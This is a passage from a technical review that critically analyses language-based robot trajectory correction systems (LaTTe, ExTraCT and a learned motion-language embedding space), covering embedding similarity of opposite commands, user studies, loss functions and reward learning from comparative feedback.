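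The overall accuracy of 73.37% implies that about 32,100 of the commands concerned an object and that LaTTe failed on almost 15,000 of them. With so many examples, its 53.48% accuracy on these commands is measurably better than chance, but a person who wants more room around a cup wouldn't notice the difference. Most of this failure was not visible in the older measure, the average distance from the target paths. That distance was only 22% larger for object commands than for moves in a fixed direction, even though accuracy fell from 93% to 53%.

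The test doesn't measure how large an error is. Training on target paths encourages a model to change the path very little when a command is unclear. If LaTTe did this, many of its mistakes may have been small.

### Mostly training examples

LaTTe had probably already been trained on most of the examples in what Yow and colleagues call a generalization experiment. The model they downloaded had been trained on about 70,000 of the dataset's 100,000 samples. They report removing the speed commands but don't mention removing the training examples. If the 70,000 were chosen at random, about 45,700 of the 65,261 test examples had also been used in training.

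This makes the result worse for LaTTe, because networks usually do best on examples they have trained on. If the model did well on its training data but failed on new scenes, the problem would be generalization, and more varied data might help. Near-chance performance on the training data would mean that the model never learned the task, or that the test gave it inputs in a different form, for example with the positions scaled differently. The team reports a single score for the training examples and the rest combined. Separate scores would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

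### Opposite commands with similar embeddings

To find out what had gone wrong, Yow and colleagues picked a random example from the dataset and tested three changes separately: moving the object, reversing the command, and changing the starting path. LaTTe had handled the original correctly but got all three variants wrong. When they moved the object or reversed the command, the new path looked much like LaTTe's output for the original example. When they changed the starting path, LaTTe shifted the path in the opposite direction to the command.

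The team looked for an explanation of the reversed command in the sentence embeddings. They searched the dataset for the sentences most similar to "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat". Of the seven nearest other sentences, four had the opposite meaning. "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.91, slightly above the 0.90 for "Walk a lot further away from the Egyptian cat". Reversing the request changed the embedding slightly less than replacing "stay" with "walk" and adding "a lot". The team concluded that such embeddings make it hard to learn how a path should change. Maurya et al. later cited this as a finding about LaTTe.

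The diagnosis is plausible, since text encoders are known to place opposites close together, but the evidence for it is weak. The team measured the figure of 0.91 with Sentence Transformers, a collection of encoders trained further to compare whole sentences, whereas LaTTe uses BERT to encode commands.

Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) tested 60 sentence encoders in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* and found that they differ a lot in how they treat opposites. The sentences in each pair differed by a single word or a "not". Most encoders trained on paraphrase data, which included sentence pairs labeled as contradictory, gave opposites a low similarity. Encoders trained on more than a billion sentence pairs of all sorts usually rated a sentence as closer to its negation than to a copy with one word replaced by a synonym. Yow and colleagues chose an encoder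 with the second kind of training, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for their system.

Chiang and colleagues also corrected each similarity for the average similarity of random sentences, because some encoders give almost every pair a high score. For example, Cao (2025) found in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that one family of encoders gave scores of 0.6 or more even to pairs that people had judged very dissimilar. Without such a baseline, it is hard to judge how high 0.91 is. BERT may be no better at separating "closer" from "further", but someone would have to measure this.

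Even if BERT's embeddings are this similar, a network can still separate the two commands if the small difference between them is consistent. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for the topic and one for the direction of the request:

"closer to the cat" = (0.977, 0.212)

"further from the cat" = (0.977, −0.212)

These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.91, even though the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. Cosine similarity combines all the numbers into one score, so the large shared topic outweighs the small difference.

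There is some evidence that such differences are consistent, at least for the word "not". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts, using text encoders of the type in CLIP. The difference was about 31% as long as the embedding and pointed in a similar direction across concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

Cao showed that a simple method can exploit such differences without retraining the encoder. For each number in the embedding, he calculated how much it helped rank a paraphrase above a sentence with the opposite meaning, and he gave the helpful numbers more weight. With 200 training examples, the average accuracy at picking the right paraphrase out of three, where guessing would give 33%, rose from 59% to 74% for eight recent encoders and from 34% to 45% for two older ones. The older encoders' accuracy was still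 poor, but the gains show that the embeddings contained information that plain cosine similarity missed.

### What the diagnosis leaves unexplained

LaTTe moved the path in the correct direction for 92.64% of the commands in the group that includes "go to the left" and "go to the right". These two commands are also opposites that differ by one word and occur in the same contexts, so their embeddings should be very similar too. If similar embeddings were enough to cause failure, these commands should have failed as well.

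"Go left" always means a push to the left, but an object command such as "further from the cup" can mean a push to either side, depending on where the cup is. To follow an object command, the network has to determine whether the person wants more distance or less, which object they mean, and which side of the path it is on. A mistake about any of these can reverse the direction of the push.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the network reads "closer" or "further" correctly with probability p, and independently gets the object's side right with probability q. The path moves the right way if both are right or both are wrong:

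P(correct) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If LaTTe distinguished "closer" from "further" as reliably as it follows commands like "left" and "right", p would be about 0.93. An accuracy of 53.48% would then require q to be about 0.54, so LaTTe would interpret the command well but locate the object only slightly better than chance. With perfect geometry, p would have to be about 0.53. The accuracy score fits both explanations equally well.

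The three variants suggest that geometry is part of the explanation. LaTTe went wrong when the team moved the object or changed the starting path, even though the command and its BERT embedding stayed the same. Confusion between opposite sentences therefore can't explain these two failures. Yow and colleagues say they couldn't explain them, but mention poor encoding of the geometry and too little training data as possible causes.

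However, all three variants came from one example. A better experiment would reverse the command in thousands of scenes and count how often LaTTe's change reversed too. It would then repeat the test by moving the object to the other side of the path instead. A small classifier trained to tell "closer" from "further" using only the BERT embeddings would test the diagnosis directly. If it succeeded on new wordings, the embeddings would be adequate and the problem would be elsewhere in the network.

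The frozen text encoder may still have hurt LaTTe's performance somewhat. Yang and colleagues later got higher accuracy in a related model by fine-tuning the encoder. But a better encoder alone probably wouldn't have fixed LaTTe, because it wouldn't have helped the network find the object.

### Matching the sentence to a hand-written change

Yow and colleagues responded with ExTraCT, which uses a pretrained encoder only to decide which change the person wants. Ordinary code then changes the path, so the system needs no training on robot motions.

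Suppose a robot arm is carrying an object across a desk with a cup, a laptop and a bowl on it, and somebody says "keep well clear of the laptop". ExTraCT would handle the command as follows.

1. An object detector finds the three objects and reports their names and positions.
2. The system fills in its templates. Each object gets two possible changes, closer and further, with nine phrases between them, such as "Stay close to laptop" and "Stay away from laptop". The six moves in fixed directions have 38 phrases. This desk therefore gives 65 phrases for 12 possible changes.
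3. The encoder embeds the command and all the phrases. Each possible change gets the score of its best phrase:

   score(change) = max over its phrases t of cos(q(t), q(command))

   Here q is the embedding. Say "Stay away from laptop" scores 0.84, "Stay close to laptop" 0.79 and "Stay away from cup" 0.62. The system picks "further from the laptop".
4. If the best score were below 0.6, the system could alert the user instead of changing the path. The team chose this threshold by trial on a small set of separate test data. Here 0.84 is high enough.
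5. The system pushes the waypoints near the laptop away from it:

   new path = original path + wF

F contains the push on each waypoint, and w sets the strength, which the team fixed at 1. Only waypoints within a radius of 0.3, presumably metres, get a push. An optimizer then adjusts the result so that the robot's joints can carry it out.

For example, a straight path might pass 20 cm from the laptop's centre, with a waypoint every 20 cm. The closest waypoint is 20 cm from the centre, its two neighbours are 28 cm away, and the next two are 45 cm away. If each push is 5 cm long, the closest waypoint ends up 25 cm from the centre and its neighbours end up 33 cm away. The other waypoints don't move.

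The fixed settings have some odd consequences. "A bit further" and "much further" produce the same change. If the path passes 35 cm from the laptop, "move closer to the laptop" does nothing, because no waypoint is within the radius. A command like "move left" pushes every waypoint, including the start and the goal, so the arm might put the cup down in a different place. Of these problems, the direction test penalizes only the path's failure to move.

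On the dataset, ExTraCT moved the path the right way for 86.10% of object commands, far more than LaTTe. The two systems were almost equal on moves in a fixed direction. ExTraCT's paths were also closer to the targets on average (2.64 against 3.41). This isn't surprising, because ExTraCT uses pushes, as did the program that generated the targets, so it applies a rule much like the one LaTTe had to learn from examples.

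The 86.10% figure also casts doubt on the diagnosis of LaTTe. ExTraCT relies on cosine similarity alone, with an encoder from the same collection that produced the 0.91, yet it usually distinguishes "closer" from "further". For most sentences, the phrase with the right meaning is slightly more similar to the sentence than its opposite is. In the Egyptian cat example, "Stay a lot further away" scored 0.98.

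### Two user studies

The dataset's sentences came from templates, so the team also tested both systems with people. The table shows the share of each system's changes that went in the right direction. The numbers of commands of each type were calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Commands | ExTraCT | LaTTe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, distance to an object | about 32,100 | 86.10% | 53.48% |
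| Dataset, fixed direction | about 33,100 | 92.27% | 92.64% |
| Simulation study, all commands | 225 | 88.00% | 55.56% |
| Simulation study, distance to an object | 144 | 96.53% | 47.22% |
| Simulation study, fixed direction | 58 | 100% | 94.83% |
| Robot study, all commands | 45 | 97.78% | 66.67% |

In the simulation study, 15 people, six of them without a background in robotics, each saw three scenes and tried five commands in each. The team supplied three commands, and participants made up the other two. For every command, the screen showed the original path and the paths changed by ExTraCT and LaTTe, without labeling which was which. Participants rated each change from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely correct). ExTraCT averaged 4.47 and LaTTe 2.84. Participants preferred ExTraCT's path in 85.5% of cases and LaTTe's in 6.2%, and all 15 said ExTraCT was better overall.

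The 225 commands included only 59 different sentences, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Everyone received the same nine supplied commands, so if the scenes were also identical, one mistake on any of them could count 15 times and lower a system's score by almost 7 percentage points. Each system also kept the same label, "1" or "2", throughout, so participants who noticed early that one system was better may have rated it more generously later. LaTTe was at a further disadvantage because it received the objects' names instead of the pictures it had trained on.

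Even so, its score of 68 out of 144 on object commands agrees well with the near-chance result on the dataset. The gap between the systems is also much too large for these problems alone to explain.

In the second study, five people corrected the motion of a real xArm-6 robot arm in three scenes, giving each system three commands per scene. In one scene, the arm had to throw rubbish into a bin without passing over the food. In another, it had to hand an apple to a dummy while staying away from a bowl and close to the table. The team varied the order of the systems between participants, and this time LaTTe received pictures. ExTraCT got 44 of 45 changes right, and LaTTe got 30. Four of the five participants preferred ExTraCT.

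However, the instructions suited ExTraCT, because they limited participants to one change at a time and ExTraCT can't handle more. The 97.78% therefore measures how well it follows simple commands, while the 88.00% from the simulation study is closer to how well it would do if people spoke freely.

### Where ExTraCT fails

ExTraCT also matches some commands to their opposites. In the simulation study, it matched "Stay further away from the pineapple" to "Stay close to pineapple" and moved the arm closer. It also matched "Move to the cake" to "Move further away from cake". All its failures on the dataset were mismatches like these, and they affected about one object command in seven.

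The 0.6 threshold offers little protection against reversed commands, because a sentence usually has a high similarity to its opposite. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a small single-author audit, tested a software check with the same cut-off. The check was supposed to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, but it missed all 56 of them. Every one had a similarity of at least 0.83, and one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A threshold can catch a command unlike anything on ExTraCT's list, but to catch a reversal, the system would need to compare the best score with the score of the opposite change and ask the user when the two are close.

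A better encoder might help. When Frias compared paraphrases and reversals that had the same number of words in common with the original, the two strongest of nine encoder setups ranked the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, while others were near chance. Yow and colleagues suggest using a larger encoder or fine-tuning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes general encoders fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples of negation.

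The quickest repair is to add phrases to the list. After the team added the phrases that ExTraCT had mismatched, such as "Move to" an object, the system matched every sentence from the simulation study correctly. But these were the same sentences that had revealed the errors, so the result doesn't show how well the system would work for new users. In Frias, one repair to the software check reached 75% accuracy on the project's own test sentences but only 53% on sentences written separately.

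The team also tried a shorter list on the 59 sentences. The number of mismatches stayed at six, but different sentences failed, and three more fell below the threshold. Whether a sentence works seems to depend a good deal on which phrases are on the list.

ExTraCT's errors are at least easy to trace. A user who sees that the system has matched "further" to "Stay close to pineapple" knows what went wrong and could stop the arm before it moves. When LaTTe moves a path the wrong way, nobody can tell whether it misinterpreted the sentence or got the object's position wrong.

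Commands that ask for two things, such as "Move away from bottle and then closer to cup", caused 10 of the 27 failures in the simulation study, and better matching wouldn't fix them. Another 12 failures came from commands for which ExTraCT has no template, such as "Move below the fridge". The percentages imply that 23 commands were neither plain object commands nor plain moves in a direction. ExTraCT got one of these right and LaTTe got two. Later systems that use language models to write code can attempt such commands.

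Maurya et al. criticize ExTraCT for depending on hand-written features. Yow and colleagues had already replied that a trained network also struggles with kinds of change that are missing from its data, and that somebody has to write similar rules to generate that data. This is a good argument against LaTTe, whose 100,000 examples came from such rules, but it wouldn't apply to a model that learned from people's corrections. Every new kind of change still takes manual work in ExTraCT. When the team adapted it to feed people with a spoon, they had to write phrases for bite size and speed, and use a different method to change the scooping motion.

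## 2024: training one space for motions and comparisons

In November 2024, Yang and colleagues presented a model that learns a shared latent space, a vector space in which motions are points and comparative commands are directions. If one motion is faster than another, its point should lie farther along the direction for "move faster". Unlike LaTTe, the model does not generate paths, and unlike ExTraCT, it does not match commands to a hand-written list. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) had described an earlier version in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, a short paper for a workshop in March.

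### Separate encoders for motions and commands

The transformers of Bucker and colleagues combine language and geometry inside the decoder and output only the new path. The decoder has no separate representation of the change, so the only way to find out how "further" alters a path is to run the model on a scene.

Yang and colleagues' model has two separate encoders. One turns a motion into an embedding φ, and the other turns a command into an embedding ψ. The model combines the two embeddings only by taking their dot product, ψ·φ, which multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds up the results. The model treats "faster" as a correct description of the change from motion A to motion B if ψ·φB is larger than ψ·φA.

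This design makes the model's comparisons consistent. Each motion has one score for "faster", so if the model rates B faster than A, it can't also rate A faster than B. If it also rates C faster than B, it must rate C faster than A. LaTTe's decoder doesn't guarantee this consistency.

LaTTe had to turn "further from the cup" into a push to one side. In the shared space, the command has the same direction wherever the cup is, because it refers to distance rather than a side. The geometric problem remains, but it moves to the trajectory encoder, which has to work out how far each motion stays from the cup.

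A drawback is that the model can only compare existing motions, so something else has to supply the candidates.

### Two motions and a sentence about the difference

Each training example consists of motion A, motion B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A, such as "Move closer to the cube". The sentence doesn't indicate which motion anyone prefers.

The team generated the triples in two simulators. In Robosuite, a Jaco robot arm picks up a cube from a table that also holds a bottle. In Meta-World, a Sawyer arm presses a button on the side of a table. To get varied motions, the team trained control programs by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that maximizes a reward, and gave each program different weights on a few hand-written features. One program might move the arm quickly, while another kept it away from the bottle. Every recorded motion lasted 500 time steps.

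| | Robosuite | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| Features | height, speed, distance to the cube, distance to the bottle, success at lifting | height, speed, distance to the button |
| Motions | 448 | 324 |
| Motions for training / validation / test | 359 / 44 / 45 | 260 / 32 / 32 |
| Hand-written sentences | 40 | 60 |
| Sentences after rewording | 629 | 660 |
| Sentences for training / validation / test | 480 / 74 / 75 | 492 / 84 / 84 |

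Because the model trains on pairs of motions, a few hundred motions provide many examples. The 359 training motions in Robosuite make 64,261 different pairs, and each pair can have a sentence for every feature.

The team wrote the first sentences by hand and used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to produce about 16 versions of each sentence for Robosuite and 11 for Meta-World. Some of the originals are awkward, such as "Move taller" and "Move more moderate". The Meta-World list is more varied and includes "Give wider berth to the button", which contains neither "farther" nor "away". It also has sentences like "Don't go up, instead go down", which mention both directions and reject one. These should be hard for a text encoder that handles negation poorly.

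The hand-written features alone determine which sentences fit a pair of motions. Yang and colleagues point out that they used these features only to create the data, and that the architecture doesn't need them. People could instead watch pairs of motions and describe the differences in their own words. But in these experiments the sentences cover five properties in one simulator and three in the other, so the encoders had no sentences about other properties to learn from.

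The features also determine what the words mean. The labels apparently depend on each feature's total over the time steps. Suppose motion A stays 30 cm from the bottle throughout, and motion B stays 32 cm away except for ten steps in which it passes within 2 cm. B's average distance is 31.4 cm, so the pair would get the label "Move farther from the bottle", although B nearly knocks the bottle over. Someone who says "farther" because they are worried about the bottle probably cares about the smallest distance.

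### Training the encoders in two stages

The trajectory encoder processes a motion one time step at a time, much like the small network that Katz and colleagues trained on driving data. At each step it takes a camera image, readings from the robot's own body (25 numbers in Robosuite and 20 in Meta-World), and the robot's next movement (four numbers), and turns them into an embedding. Tien and colleagues averaged these embeddings over the 500 steps to get a single vector φ for the whole motion.

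An average does not preserve the order of events. "Slow down at the end" could still work if the encoder can detect the end of the task from the image, for example because the gripper has reached the cube. A command about the second of two similar passes over the table would be harder, because the steps of both passes look alike and go into the same average.

Yang and colleagues encoded the text with T5, a language model already trained on a large body of text. They write that training a text encoder from scratch would have required a prohibitively large and diverse set of triples. In the first stage, they froze T5 and trained only the trajectory encoder, fitting its motion embeddings to T5's existing sentence embeddings. In the second stage, they trained both encoders together, so that the sentence embeddings could change too. This order probably protects T5, because an untrained trajectory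 encoder places motions more or less at random, and adjusting T5 to fit those positions could destroy what it had learned about language.

The workshop version used BERT instead of T5, with the same two stages. It also had a third network, which tried to reconstruct each motion from its embedding. Training penalized the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

L_recon = ‖τA − τ̂A‖² + ‖τB − τ̂B‖²

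Here τ̂A and τ̂B are the reconstructed motions. This loss was meant to make the embeddings keep enough information about the motions. In that version, the robot's state was a list of 65 numbers. Yang and colleagues switched to camera images, which are much harder to reconstruct, and dropped the loss.

Without the reconstruction loss, training doesn't push the encoder to keep a property that the sentences never mention. Suppose some motions are jerky and others smooth. If no sentence is about smoothness, the encoder can discard the difference without increasing the training loss, and no later command could recover it. The reconstruction loss would have discouraged this, though it wouldn't have linked smoothness to any words.

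### The alignment loss

The main loss compares the sentence's embedding with the step from one motion to the other:

L_align = −log σ(ψ·(φB − φA))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The loss is low when the step from A to B points in the same direction as the command and high when it points in the opposite direction.

Suppose the space has two axes, the first for speed and the second for distance to a cup. Motion A is at φA = (0.2, 0.1) and motion B is at φB = (0.7, 0.1), so B is faster but equally far from the cup. The step from A to B is (0.5, 0).

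| Command | ψ | ψ·(φB − φA) | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faster" | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| "Farther from the cup" | (0, 1) | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| "Slower" | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 38% | 0.974 |

If the label is "faster", training can lower the loss from 0.474 by moving B farther to the right, moving A to the left, or turning ψ closer to the direction of the step. If "slower" had the same embedding as "faster", it would also get 62%. Pairs labeled "slower" would then have a high loss, so training would move the two embeddings apart.

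The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the motions' embeddings in place of their features and the sentence's embedding in place of a person's weights. In effect, "faster" is the reward function of someone who cares only about speed. Katz and colleagues had trained one set of weights for each driver, together with one learned feature. This model learns a set of weights for every sentence, along with all the features that the sentences share.

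Left to itself, the alignment loss has an easy way to fall. If training doubles the length of φA and φB, the step becomes (1, 0) and the loss for "faster" drops from 0.474 to 0.313, although the model orders the motions exactly as before. Yang and colleagues therefore added a second loss that limits the lengths:

L_norm = a·(max(‖φA‖ − 1, 0) + max(‖φB‖ − 1, 0)) + b·(‖ψ‖ − 1)²

The settings a and b weight each part. The first part is zero as long as both motions lie inside the unit ball (within a distance of 1 from the origin) and grows when they leave it. The second part pulls every command toward a length of 1. It appears in the paper as ‖ψ − 1‖², but according to the text it keeps the length near 1. Training minimizes the sum of L_align and L_norm.

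If all the vectors are within these limits, the dot product can't exceed 2. It reaches 2 when A and B lie at opposite ends of the ball and the command points straight from one to the other, which gives a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.127.

### What the loss leaves open

Yang and colleagues write that the alignment lets one find an improved motion's embedding by adding the command's embedding to the original, as φA + ψ. This doesn't follow from the loss, which depends on the direction of the step from A to B but doesn't require φA + ψ to equal φB. In the example, φA + ψ is (1.2, 0.1), while the faster motion is at (0.7, 0.1). The sum is as far past B as B is from A, and it lies outside the unit ball, although training is meant to keep all motions inside it.

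The overshoot can happen with other numbers too, because a command of length 1 takes a motion from the centre of the ball to its edge. After "faster", a motion stays inside the ball only if it started well on the slow side.

A stricter loss that required φA + ψ to equal φB wouldn't work either. Take three motions, each faster than the one before. "Faster" describes the change from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, so the stricter loss would require

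φB = φA + ψ, φC = φB + ψ and φC = φA + ψ.

The first two equations give φC = φA + 2ψ, which agrees with the third only if ψ is zero. The word vectors for "king" and "queen" don't have this problem, because the step from male to female has only one size. A comparison like "faster" fits steps of every size, so it can specify a direction but not how far to go. The alignment loss is therefore a sensible choice, but treating φA + ψ as the position of a real motion is doubtful. This matters less for picking the best candidate from a set of motions, which needs only the direction, than for the team's method for learning rewards, which uses the sum itself.

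The loss also doesn't require distances in the space to match the sizes of the real differences between motions. Suppose three motions have speeds of 10, 11 and 50 cm per second. Every pair gets the same label, "faster", so the loss has no information about the sizes of the gaps. Within the unit ball, it is lowest when the motions sit at −1, 0 and 1 along the "faster" direction, which puts the 11 cm per second motion halfway between the other two. A real encoder probably wouldn't space them this evenly, since it computes positions from what happens in each motion, and two motions with nearly the same speed should get similar embeddings.

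Degree words have the same problem. "A bit faster" would naturally be a short vector such as (0.2, 0), and "a lot faster" a longer one such as (1, 0). But the norm loss penalizes the short vector, and the alignment loss also favours longer ones. Since the penalty on length is soft, some variation could survive, but nothing in the labels would teach the model to connect length with degree. The Meta-World list contains "Make sure to go much faster, rather than slower" as just another way to say "Move faster", apparently for any pair in which the second motion is faster. Bucker and colleagues did better here, because "very" and "a bit" changed the strength of the push in LaTTe's training data, so their decoder had examples from which to learn how far to move a path.

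### Accuracy on new pairs and sentences

Yang and colleagues tested the space on motions and sentences kept out of training. They counted a test example as correct if ψ·(φB − φA) was above zero, meaning the model rated the sentence a better description than its reverse. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The model got 84.9% right in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World when both encoders were trained together, compared with 76.3% and 73.4% when T5 stayed frozen throughout. Fine-tuning the text encoder removed a little over a third of the errors in both simulators. If the frozen version didn't get extra training in place of the second stage, part of this gain may have come from longer training.

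A frozen encoder that places opposites close together would explain the lower scores. Suppose T5 embeds "faster" as (0.977, 0.212) and "slower" as (0.977, −0.212). The trajectory encoder can't change these vectors, so it has to put faster motions almost straight up the second axis. A step of (0, 0.5) then gives "faster" a probability of just 53%, compared with 62% when the two commands point in opposite directions. If the step drifts sideways to (0.15, 0.5), both dot products are positive, and the model classifies the change as both "faster" and "slower". Fine-tuning T5 can turn the two commands away from each other, which makes it much easier for the trajectory encoder to separate faster motions from slower ones.

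Bucker and colleagues froze LaTTe's encoders because they worried that fine-tuning would tie the encoders to the training phrases. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved accuracy on sentences that weren't in the training data, so their encoder hadn't merely memorised the training phrases. However, GPT-3.5 had written the new sentences in the same way as the old ones, so the test couldn't show whether fine-tuning hurts accuracy on the less orderly things that people say to robots.

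We can't compare 84.9% with the scores of LaTTe and ExTraCT on the direction test. Those systems had to change a path, while this model only had to choose between two answers about a pair of existing motions, so it couldn't fail by producing a strange motion.

The sign of the dot product is a lenient criterion for a single pair. A "faster" vector of (0.6, 0.8) points more toward distance than toward speed, but it gives 0.3 for the step (0.5, 0) and counts as correct. Over many pairs such a tilt does show up, because the vector would fail on motions that are faster but closer to the cup. A rough calculation can turn accuracy into an angle. If the steps between test motions point equally in all directions, and a tilted command vector is the only source of error, then

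accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°.

An accuracy of 84.9% would correspond to a tilt of 27°, and 82.9% to 31°. At 27°, moving one unit in the requested direction also causes half a unit of some other change. With T5 frozen, the tilts would be 43° and 48°, so the unwanted change would be about as large as the intended one.

Real errors may be distributed differently, and many could come from pairs of motions that hardly differ. If speeds are spread evenly over a range, 19% of pairs differ by less than a tenth of that range. A model that guessed on those pairs and got all the others right would score 90.5%, and few users would object to its mistakes. But a model that was always right about two of Meta-World's three features, height and speed, and guessed about the third, distance to the button, would score 83.3%, which is almost exactly what Yang and colleagues found. Accuracy for each feature would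 have distinguished a model with many harmless errors from one that had failed to learn an entire kind of command.

The test sets also contain far fewer motions than pairs. The 45 test motions in Robosuite make 990 pairs, and the 32 in Meta-World make 496, so if the encoder misplaces one motion, it can get up to 44 pairs wrong in Robosuite or 31 in Meta-World.

Another weakness is that some of the features overlap. The team measured success at lifting either by whether the cube rose above a set height or by a score that included the gripper's distance to the cube, so "Lift the cube better" and "Move closer to the cube" will often fit the same pairs. A model that failed to distinguish these commands could still do well on the test, because the test motions come from the same kinds of control program and have the same overlap.

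Tien and colleagues had reported similar scores from 218 motions in Robosuite, with 0.871 for a full-sized BERT and 0.862 and 0.861 for two much smaller versions. They describe the score as the value of σ(ψ·(φB − φA)) on the validation data, so it may be an average probability instead of a share of correct answers. This makes it hard to tell whether the later model was any better. But the three versions of BERT scored about the same, so telling apart five features and two directions in template-like sentences apparently doesn't require a large language model.

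### New wordings, but no new features

The held-out sentences test whether the model can handle a new wording for a feature it has learned. If "Keep a larger distance from the button" is in the training set, the test set might contain a version with "gap" instead of "distance". This matters because people vary their words. The test also gives a success rate on new wordings, which Bucker and colleagues hadn't reported for their first transformer.

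The difficulty of the test depends on whether the team divided the sentences before or after rewording them. Tien and colleagues first divided their 32 original sentences into 22 for training and 10 for validation, then had GPT-3.5 reword each group separately. Even so, 8 of the 110 validation sentences were identical to training sentences. Yang and colleagues describe the rewording first and the division afterwards. If they worked in that order and divided the sentences at random, each original in Robosuite would have about 12 versions in the training set and two in the test set. Most test sentences would then have other versions of the same original in the training set, which would make the test easier than it sounds.

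The test sentences are all about height, speed, the distance to a known object, or success at the task, so none of them involves a new feature. The model couldn't learn a new feature such as the one in "Keep the gripper level" from these motions, because the gripper pointed straight down in every one. T5 would still turn the sentence into a vector, and that vector would have a dot product with every motion. The best embedding for such a command would be zero, meaning that none of the known directions applies, but the norm loss pushes every command's embedding toward a length of 1. The model would therefore respond with some mixture of changes in height, speed and distance, and the user couldn't tell from its output that the feature was unfamiliar.

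ExTraCT at least has a threshold for detecting commands unlike any on its list. A similar check might work here, such as comparing a new sentence with the training sentences before using its embedding, but neither paper tried one.

Yang and colleagues found that their model could generalize to some extent in the language people used, but they acknowledge that it is limited to feedback about objects in its training data. As a remedy, they suggest using image annotations to generate sentences about every object in view.

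This limit follows from how the space represents objects. LaTTe's separate list of objects lets it, in principle, handle an object it has never seen, but the shared space has no such list. "Farther from the cube" and "farther from the bottle" are two separate directions, and the trajectory encoder learned from labeled pairs to measure each distance. T5 may well place "mug" near "bottle", but the model would then only treat a command about the mug as one about the bottle.

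The two robots' body readings differ in length, so each simulator needs its own trajectory encoder. The team tested each encoder only on the task it had trained on. For a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, they recorded another 321 motions and prepared another 496 sentences about speed, distance to a pan, and success at picking up a spoon. Adding a mug to that kitchen would probably require recording motions at various distances from the mug, writing sentences about the differences, and training the encoders again.

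## 2024: using the space to improve motions and learn preferences

The trained space can be used to identify which of two motions is faster, but not to generate new motions. Yang and colleagues used it in two ways. In iterative improvement, the robot responds to each command by switching to a better motion from a fixed set. In reward learning, the system fits a reward function to a series of commands from one person and can then use that function to rank the whole set.

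### Picking the next motion from a fixed set

Iterative improvement starts with a poor motion. The person watches it and gives a command, and the system searches its set for the motion with the highest value of

ψ·(φ′ − φ₀) / (‖φ′‖ ‖φ₀‖)

Here φ₀ is the embedding of the current motion, φ′ that of a candidate, and ψ that of the command. The robot performs the selected candidate, the person gives another command, and the process repeats.

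Yang and colleagues call this score a cosine similarity, but their formula divides by the lengths of the two motions' embeddings instead of the lengths of the command and the step from φ₀ to φ′. The score can therefore exceed 1, and it tends to favour large steps, whereas a true cosine measures only a step's direction. The same formula appears in the workshop paper by Tien and colleagues and in the journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), though the code may differ.

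Take the space with two axes again, the first for speed and the second for distance to a cup. Suppose a person's reward is w·φ with weights w = (0.8, 0.6), so they care about both but slightly more about speed. The set contains three motions:

| Motion | Embedding | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| C, fast but close to the cup | (0.9, −0.3) | 0.54 |
| D, slow but far from the cup | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.62 |
| E, fairly fast and fairly far | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.92 |

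The robot starts with C, and the person says "farther from the cup". D scores 1.40 and E scores 1.03, so the robot switches to D. D is too slow, so the person says "faster". C scores 0.93 and E scores 0.72, so the robot goes back to C. The person can alternate between these two commands forever and never see E, the motion they would like best.

The method chooses each motion using only the current motion and the latest command, so when the robot returns to C, the system has no record that the person wanted more distance. Yang and colleagues say this lack of memory is why their simulated robots got stuck in loops between motions that were good but not the best.

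In this example, the problem is also partly due to the formula. After the first command, a true cosine would give 0.98 to E and 0.83 to D, and the robot would find the best motion immediately. But a true cosine could also give a perfect score to a motion that is faster by an amount nobody would notice, as long as nothing else changed.

The step from C to D also shows how much this method differs from trajectory reshaping. The person asked only for more distance, but the robot also lost most of its speed. LaTTe's training targets kept the rest of the path much as it was, whereas here the robot can only swap one whole motion for another. Yang and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning or a planner could search for new motions instead, though this would take more computation.

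Tien and colleagues ran the first test in March 2024, with the 22 motions in their validation set. In each of 100 trials, they gave a simulated user random weights, started with the worst motion under those weights, and let the user give 15 commands. The average reward rose, and it rose faster when the user always named the feature with the largest gap between the current motion and the best one than when the choice was partly random. The team had thought that improving one feature might make others worse and lower the reward. They saw no sign of this, which they attributed to the small number of motions.

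Yang and colleagues repeated the test in both simulators with their new encoders, again using 15 steps and 100 runs. The average reward improved in each but stayed below that of the best motion.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from understanding the commands, because neither team reports a comparison with random choices. If a run starts with the worst motion, any other choice is at least as good, and picking motions at random would bring the reward up to the average of the set. Some of the loops would be easy to avoid if the system remembered the motions it had already shown or let the person say "the one before was better".

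### Turning one command into several comparisons

Reward learning uses all the commands a person has given, so it doesn't have to forget the request for more distance when the request for more speed arrives. For each query, the robot shows a randomly chosen motion, and the person says how to improve it. (A method for choosing more useful motions followed in 2025.)

Yang and colleagues built on the preference comparison. The Bradley-Terry formula needs two options and a winner, but the person has watched only one motion. The system therefore adds the command's embedding to the motion's embedding and treats the sum, φ + ψ, as an imaginary motion that the person would like better. Tien and colleagues had planned this as future work.

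The reward function r is a neural network that takes an embedding and returns a score. The explicit loss trains it to score the imaginary motion above the one the person saw:

L_explicit = −log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ))

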